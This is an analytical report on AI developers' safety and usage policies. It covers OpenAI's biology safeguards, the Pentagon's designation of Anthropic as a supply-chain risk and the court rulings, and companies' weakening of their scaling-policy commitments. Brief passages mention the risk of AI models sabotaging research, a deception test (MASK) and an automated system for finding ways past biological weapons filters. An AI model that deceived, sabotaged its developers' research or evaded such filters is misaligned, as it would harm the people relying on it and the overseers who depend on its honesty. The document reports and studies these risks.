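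Outsiders who want to run their own comparison have little time. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026 and plans to retire it from ordinary chats on 23 December. Developers can often keep using an old model through OpenAI's programming interface after it leaves ChatGPT. But that version may lack ChatGPT's system messages and other safeguards, so testing it won't show exactly what ChatGPT users got.

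### Stricter rules on biology

OpenAI tightened its biological safeguards while it was relaxing its rules on speech. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause biological harm, according to the company's safety report, part of which ConductAtlas (2026) reproduces. It still applied the safeguards it reserves for models with high biological capability. For controversial speech, OpenAI had taken the opposite approach and wanted a good reason before restricting the model.

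The same difference appears in how the model declines. In one example in the October 2025 Spec, a user asks for help growing a tiny sample of a dangerous pathogen into a larger one. OpenAI had by then softened its answer about bombs, but it kept the one-line refusal for the pathogen request and added a note that "a hard refusal is appropriate for malicious intent". The model may still answer a factual question, such as whether American law regulates the Ebola virus. Anthropic's separate filters also specifically target chemical and biological weapons.

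Strict rules lead models to refuse legitimate requests, because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask similar questions. OpenAI has responded by checking who is asking. On 30 October 2026 it began offering GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a model for advanced work in the life sciences, to a limited set of customers. OpenAI must approve both the organisation and its individual users, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Approval for a less advanced Rosalind service isn't enough, and the model is off for large companies until an administrator enables it.

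OpenAI had taken a similar approach to cybersecurity in August. Its *Changelog* describes two levels of access for approved defenders who look for security flaws with permission. In both fields, the company can give experts more help than it gives other users.

Like the unlocking service that DJI found so burdensome, this requires someone to review every applicant. But DJI provided unlocks free to people who had already bought a drone, while OpenAI charges approved customers to use the model, so each approval can bring in revenue. That gives OpenAI a commercial reason to keep the checks running, at least while applicants are few and pay well, but also a reason to approve too many of them.

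OpenAI also resisted pressure to loosen its rules in areas other than biology. In October 2025 it required its models to avoid reinforcing delusions or mania and to discourage people from depending on them emotionally, though many users would have preferred a more affectionate companion. Its rules on private information hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, even for details available somewhere online.

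OpenAI has relaxed rules mainly where a wrong answer would offend someone, and kept or tightened them where it could contribute to serious harm or create legal trouble for the company. Song lyrics show this most clearly. Anyone can find them in seconds, and reading them hurts nobody, so the argument against needless refusals applies to them as much as to an erotic story. The obvious difference is that a music publisher can sue, and all three versions of the Spec have the model decline to reproduce a copyrighted song.

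## Bans on military use, and pressure from a government customer

A government customer that dislikes an AI developer's restrictions can complain or switch suppliers, as any customer can, but it can also use its legal powers against the developer. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. OpenAI, Meta and Google had already loosened their rules on military work, though none had faced such a penalty.

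### How a vendor can limit a military customer

A vendor can forbid certain uses in its contract, train the model to refuse them, or stop supplying the customer. All of these are hard to check on a classified network, because the vendor's staff can't see what people ask the model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how this worked for Claude Gov. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025.

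| Limit | What it does on Claude Gov | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Forbid particular uses | The Pentagon, because Anthropic can't see its prompts |
| Trained refusals | Make the model decline some requests | The Pentagon and cloud companies, which test each new model before approving it |
| Monitoring | Gives prompts a risk score but can't block them | Not Anthropic, which has no access to the scores |
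| Ending service | Denies the Pentagon newer models | Both sides, though Anthropic can't shut down a model already installed |

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might choose a target and launch a strike by itself. The court found that these bans were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

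If an official used Claude Gov to spy on Americans in bulk, Anthropic would probably find out only from a whistleblower, a journalist or a lawsuit, so the ban depended almost entirely on the customer's honesty. It could still matter, because it would give the Pentagon's lawyers a reason to object and Anthropic a reason to end the contract.

### How OpenAI, Meta and Google changed their rules

| Company | Before | After |
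|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | Don't "harm yourself or others", for example by using the service to "develop or use weapons" |
| Meta, November 2024 | No use of Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | The same ban, with an exception for US defence and security agencies and their contractors |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons designed mainly to injure people, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No list of banned uses, but a promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights |

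OpenAI removed its ban on military use on 10 January 2024, in a general rewrite that it said would make the policy clearer. It didn't announce the removal. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that a spokesperson would not say whether the new rule against harm covered all military use. OpenAI later said it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It told Army Technology that the old policy had left unclear whether such work counted as "military".

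That was a good reason to permit defensive cybersecurity, but OpenAI could have done that with a narrow exception. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI, told The Intercept that by banning only weapons, OpenAI left itself room to support the systems that run military operations. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objected that the new policy put legality ahead of safety, since much weapons work is lawful. Palazzolo pointed out in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the change could also open up the lucrative defence market. That December, OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

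The old ban may have been weaker than it looked. In 2023 OpenAI had declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it.

Meta's ban was even harder to enforce because Llama is an open-weight model. A few days before Meta announced its exception, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an older version of Llama. The ban had therefore failed to stop a foreign military while deterring American contractors who followed the rules. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world standard. Meta's partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. In May 2025, Meta and Anduril announced that they would develop headsets for American soldiers.

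Google had adopted its pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When Google dropped the pledge, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

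The three companies argued that their bans blocked useful work or held back democratic countries. None of them showed that the banned uses had become less dangerous. These are serious arguments for working with the military, but they don't explain why Google, for example, needed to give up its specific promise on surveillance.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic did not object to military work in general, and American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put a similar term in all its contracts for AI services.

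Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to the limits at a meeting in December, but that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get one. He took this as a demand for a role in approving military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond the limits themselves, but a military would understandably dislike having to call a company for an exception.

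On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly obtain Claude without restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what the country needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

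Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that depended on them. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

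### What rivals agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater".

OpenAI's limits sound much like Anthropic's, but their effect depends crucially on who decides what they mean. A limit that forbids only what the law already forbids adds little to the phrase "all lawful purposes", and the government can loosen it by changing the law or how it interprets the law. Anthropic wanted its two limits to apply even where the law allowed the use.

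### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so it had to sue in two courts. In March, the California court blocked one designation and the wider bans. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to pause the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war.

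On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. It found that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misused the law on supply-chain risks. It also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Before the ruling, the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could use a back door to interfere with Claude during a military operation.

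A week later Michael said that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The second designation was still in force, and the appeals court upheld it two to one on 25 September.

The disagreement comes partly from differences between the two laws. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system. The 2018 law that the D.C. Circuit applied in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) covers "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" one. A supplier that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks fits the 2018 law's description more easily.

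The judges also viewed the same events differently. The appeals court's majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California court examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

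The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. The California court traced the Pentagon's complaint about an operation to a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. Amodei confirmed before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

On free speech, the majority reasoned that the Pentagon kept offering Anthropic work during its years of campaigning for AI safety, and acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The California court answered a similar argument by pointing out that the contract limits had also existed for two years without causing alarm, and that the Pentagon had complained in its own memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile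 manner through the press". The timing alone can't show whether the refusal or the criticism led to the punishment, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal of the contract term and a public criticism. The memo is better evidence, and it suggests that the publicity at least made the punishment harsher.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, concluded that the 2018 law didn't authorise the Pentagon's action. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

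On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the rehearing, since it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal the California ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

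### What the designation cost

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made these projections as a litigant and assumed that the government could enforce everything it had announced, much of which the March injunction prevented.

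Some of the damage is better documented. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, and the Treasury and several other agencies cut off access to Claude within days. One business partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration that had nothing to do with weapons. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that government contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

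The designation also caused problems for the government's side. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude, and trade associations said their members might have to redesign products that used it. In April the National Security Agency and NASA still reportedly began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. Having a product the government needed probably protected Anthropic from some of the harm, and a weaker company might have had to give in.

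### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is that its decisions are under democratic control: voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier could set its own moral limits, commanders might have to follow dozens of sets of private rules on top of the law. They also need to know before an operation that their equipment will work. After the appeals court's April decision, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said that military authority belonged to the president and the Pentagon, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

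Anthropic's defenders can reply that refusing to sell a product is different from commanding an army. A manufacturer often knows better than its customer what its product can't do safely, and Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly a warning about reliability. The Pentagon's position is harder to defend on surveillance, because requiring that use be "lawful" offers weak protection if lawmakers never considered what AI makes possible. Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

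Both arguments support letting the Pentagon buy elsewhere. The California court said the Pentagon was free to do so, and Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that the government could simply not buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The disagreement is over whether the government may also label the supplier a security risk.

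Claude was also inside contractors' products, so ending the Pentagon's direct contracts wouldn't have removed it. That might justify a narrow rule against using Claude in military systems, but it doesn't justify Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all. The offer to keep negotiating after the designation also makes it hard to believe that the Pentagon feared sabotage. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the appeals ruling also leaves other contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

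### A penalty for keeping a safeguard

The state can add a penalty for keeping a safeguard. This puts another term on the right-hand side of the earlier rule for when a company keeps one:

*B + pL > C + sM + qK*

Here *q* is the chance that the government punishes the company for keeping the safeguard, and *K* is the cost of that punishment. The vendor in the earlier invented example kept a safeguard that was worth $12 million a year and cost $10 million. A 5% chance of a $100 million government penalty would raise the expected cost to $15 million, and the vendor would drop the safeguard.

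This pressure is unusual because it comes from the government, which could instead make the safeguard compulsory. If Congress banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, every supplier would have the same limit and none would lose a contract over it. Without such a law, the Pentagon can favour suppliers with fewer limits. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared being treated as Anthropic was.

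Anthropic sued rather than give up its limits, so a company can keep a safeguard even under this much pressure. But the limits applied only to Claude. If the Pentagon uses another company's model for the same purpose, Anthropic's refusal protects people only to the extent that the other model is less capable or has its own limits.

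## AI companies' safety policies, and pressure from rivals

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Anthropic replaced its safety policy. The company kept its limits on military use but, citing competition, dropped a 2023 promise to stop training or releasing models if the right protections weren't ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had clauses in their policies that take account of what rivals do.

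### How an if-then policy works

These policies consist of if-then commitments. The company describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, called the *capability threshold*, and tests its models for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain protections in place or pause until they are ready.

Anthropic, for example, sets its threshold for ordinary chemical and biological weapons at a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use one. Such a model needs protections that Anthropic calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which include filters on what the model reads and writes, checks on users who want exemptions, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights. From October 2024, Anthropic had to run a full round of tests after a fourfold rise in *effective compute*,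 which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, or after six months of improvements to a trained model.

A company with such a policy doesn't pay for expensive protections before it needs them. People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can also agree on what to do if it does. The weakness is that the company itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and deciding that it has may create months of extra work.

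Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Eight days earlier, it had changed a footnote to exclude more insiders from the threats its security standard had to cover. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that someone seeking a weapon was more likely to get around the safeguards on the public version. That may be correct, but the company changed the requirement just before it had to meet it.

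### From a promise to pause to promises with conditions

The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build larger models exceeded its ability to protect them. In October 2024, Anthropic softened this commitment. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", for instance by using simpler measures that gave the same assurance. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared the two texts and found that Anthropic's account of the revision did not mention this change. The basic promise remained, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections.

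Anthropic's safety policy included an exception for rivals from the first version, according to GovAI. That version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor coming close to causing a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version was much broader. It let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate the risk.

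Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its commitment to the ASL-3 protections, whatever its rivals do. It moved stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop state-backed thieves, into a list of recommendations for the industry, explaining that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

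Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with three promises that depend on what its rivals do. In these promises, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close to one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
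| Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the rivals' protections, and delay until it can |
| A rival has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic will rarely be in the first situation. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that leading American AI companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The second promise requires evidence about every serious competitor, so one careless company releases Anthropic from it. If rivals are both close and careless, the case that worries Anthropic most, it has not promised any delay.

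In that case, the company must explain in its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, why it is continuing. If the decision to continue relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy can approve it themselves.

GovAI pointed out that the new policy also reverses Anthropic's starting point, from strong protections that it could lower if rivals fell short to weaker ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. This matters a great deal if other companies copy the policy. Under the old approach, two companies could keep strong protections indefinitely, because each would lower its own only if the other did. Under the new one, both can stay at the weaker level just as long while each waits for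 the other to move, even though each would willingly match the other.

The policy's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public but non-binding goals for safety work. Anthropic completed one of them in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system at least as good at finding ways past its biological weapons filters as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had set the comparison and the deadline in advance.

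### The latest revision

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, mostly concerns Risk Reports. Anthropic must now disclose when it removes material from a report's public version. It also now only has to give the complete report to at least 200 staff, instead of everyone with regular clearance, because some of the contents are highly sensitive.

The more important change was to the threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI makes two years' normal progress in one, probably because of automation, and progress looks likely to accelerate further. For example, if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the total gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and two years'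 progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The July version made clear that steady progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because Anthropic wants to detect the start of a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI at an increasing rate. But a company could come to rely heavily on AI systems to do its research, and so risk sabotage by them, long before the speed of progress doubled.

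### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic argued that the total danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to add protections and the rest carried on, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models and would lose its influence over other developers. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

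How far this is true depends on how much rivals would slow down in response, how careful they are, and how much Anthropic's safety work depends on having the best models. The race models discussed earlier suggest that rivals would slow down somewhat, but less than they would under a common rule. Anthropic would probably lose its influence if it paused for several years, but probably not if it paused for a few weeks.

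The argument also doesn't fully explain the change, because the old exception already covered careless rivals. Anthropic could have kept its promise and used the exception if needed, but it would first have had to identify a rival that had passed the threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

A better argument for the change is that the old policy discouraged honesty. As GovAI explained it, the policy made crossing a threshold so burdensome that Anthropic had a reason not to admit it had done so. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold of being able to automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to show how it had reduced the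 risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only the higher one.

Given that timing, Anthropic may have replaced the old threshold because it saw that the threshold was encouraging bad judgements, or to remove an obligation that was about to become burdensome. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which counts in its favour.

GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more positively. They thought the collective problem was real, and that it was better for the company to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honour. They had never thought a pause very likely, but they argued that a real one would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to act. They didn't expect a Risk Report in which a company admits to unacceptable danger to have the same effect.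 They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding new reports.

GovAI also thought Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. It added that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei (2026) has since moved in that direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes federal legislation that would put outside evaluators inside AI companies and limit the speed of development.

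In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the premise that Anthropic needs to be at the front. Amodei believes that a leading company can start a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz replies that staying in the lead also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks spreading them does not justify speeding up the race. He also notes that, as Amodei admits, a company in second place can still set an example.

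On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement whose signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the end of the promise to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so the statement is better evidence of lost trust than of agreement about what Anthropic should do.

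### The threshold Anthropic met in November

In a filing to investors on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the new policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) noted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a document published the day before the filing had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the company's newest model had not met the threshold. These conclusions can both be true, because the filing was about the company's direction and the earlier document was about a single model.

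Outsiders could check this only partly. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an unusually well-informed review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers. Competition therefore weakened the outside check as well as the promise to pause.

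Meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop, but on 30 November it announced a six-week delay to *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The delay was mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment work. Lotz said no security incident had prompted it, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new leading model to help improve later ones. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

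These steps are good evidence that Anthropic will accept some competitive disadvantage without a binding promise. They also weaken its case against pausing alone, at least briefly, since it evidently thought a six-week delay was tolerable. An open-ended pause would set it back much further, and nothing in the policy requires one while rivals are close.

### Clauses about rivals at other companies

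In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy that allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. It also promises to stay more protective than the rival. Zhu found that OpenAI openly listed the clause among the changes in that version of the policy.

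In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a clause to its safety policy that lets it consider *marginal risk* when deciding whether to release a model. Marginal risk is the danger the model would add to what rivals' models already pose.

It is reasonable for one company to consider marginal risk, but this reasoning can cause problems when several companies use it. Suppose one developer releases a model with weak biological safeguards. A second can argue that releasing a model with similarly weak safeguards adds little danger, and a third can then point to both. Each step looks small, but safeguards end up weak across the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would limit this weakening, provided that someone can compare the two companies' safeguards.

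xAI has changed its policy without giving any account of what it changed. Zhu examined four revisions between February 2025 and June 2026 and found no changelog or announcement for any of them. In the last one, xAI dropped a numerical limit under which its models had to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK, and substituted general criteria for acceptable risk. A company that can do this without explanation hardly needs a clause about its rivals.

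### How well companies keep their promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make voluntary commitments, including testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft. Sixteen companies had signed by 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored them on 30 indicators, based on their public disclosures. The average score was 53% overall but 17% for the security of model weights, on which 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

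Those scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company may protect its model weights well but keep the details from potential thieves, so a score of 17% doesn't mean it neglected the rest of the work. But outsiders can't credit protections they can't see, and a company could at least let an independent auditor confirm them. The signatories were also very different businesses, and some commitments suited the developers of the largest models better than they suited the other signatories.

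In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Few companies had said clearly what level of capability would make them pause. The researchers also tracked revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind, the two companies that updated their policies during the study.

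Google DeepMind and xAI had both made some wording less exact. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research had originally referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version compared it with "historical rates", which makes it harder to say when a model has reached the threshold. xAI had replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues scored only the written policies, so a company's practices could be better or worse than its score. They also observed that without a list of changes, outsiders can't tell whether a company is adapting its policy or weakening it.

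Zhu took up that problem in September 2026. The study covers twelve revisions by seven companies and follows 710 commitments from one version to the next. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result. These are eight of the revisions:

| Revision | Commitments weakened, moved out or removed | Strengthened | Added |
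|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Across all twelve revisions, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments and weakened, moved or removed 230 of them (75%). They also added 173 new ones. If the additions count as improvements, just under half of all the changes were for the worse. Zhu's count gives additions and losses the same weight, though a new promise to publish a report doesn't necessarily make up for a lost promise to pause.

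Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn of each change. For 64% of the changes, the account failed to identify the change or to show its direction. About half of these were covered only in general terms, such as a mention that safeguard requirements had changed. The rest, 30% of all changes, weren't mentioned at all. These figures exclude xAI's revisions because the company gave no account of them.

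Companies did not fully disclose 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. The gap almost disappears if mentioning the general subject counts as disclosure. Companies therefore seem to describe their improvements more precisely, but Zhu's figures don't show that they hide bad news completely. Anthropic announced at length that it was ending its promise to pause, but did not mention dropping its commitment to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger protections.

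The study has important limits. Zhu used Claude models to help classify the changes and check the results, and no other person classified them independently. Zhu counted revisions that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakening it, although excluding them only lowers the share of weakening changes from 75% to 70%. The checks agreed well on the direction of a change but less well on whether the company had fully disclosed it. Zhu also did not compare AI companies with companies in other industries, which may revise their promises just as quietly.

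A count of changes also can't show why companies made them. Some rules should be dropped, and companies can have reasons other than competition to weaken a rule. The clauses in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies, and Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0 of its policy, are more direct evidence of pressure from competitors.

### Agreements among rivals without a law

A joint promise should help if each company fears being the only one to hold back. The White House accord of September 2026 is the broadest recent attempt at such a promise among American companies. On 3 December the White House announced that the six signatories had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

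The accord is easier to check than the 2023 commitments because it sets dates, such as 1 January for having an auditor. A company that misses a deadline mainly risks embarrassment and the government's displeasure. How much the audits achieve will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and publish. At Anthropic, for example, METR had excellent access but could not share its best evidence.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, went further and argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman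 wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control to it, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

To share a limit, developers need to measure their models in the same way. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). If a model typically gives the word that actually comes next a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity is 20. A better model that gives that word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, which falls from about 3.0 to 2.3 in this example. Under Pachocki's plan, each developer would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand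 and monitor its models well enough.

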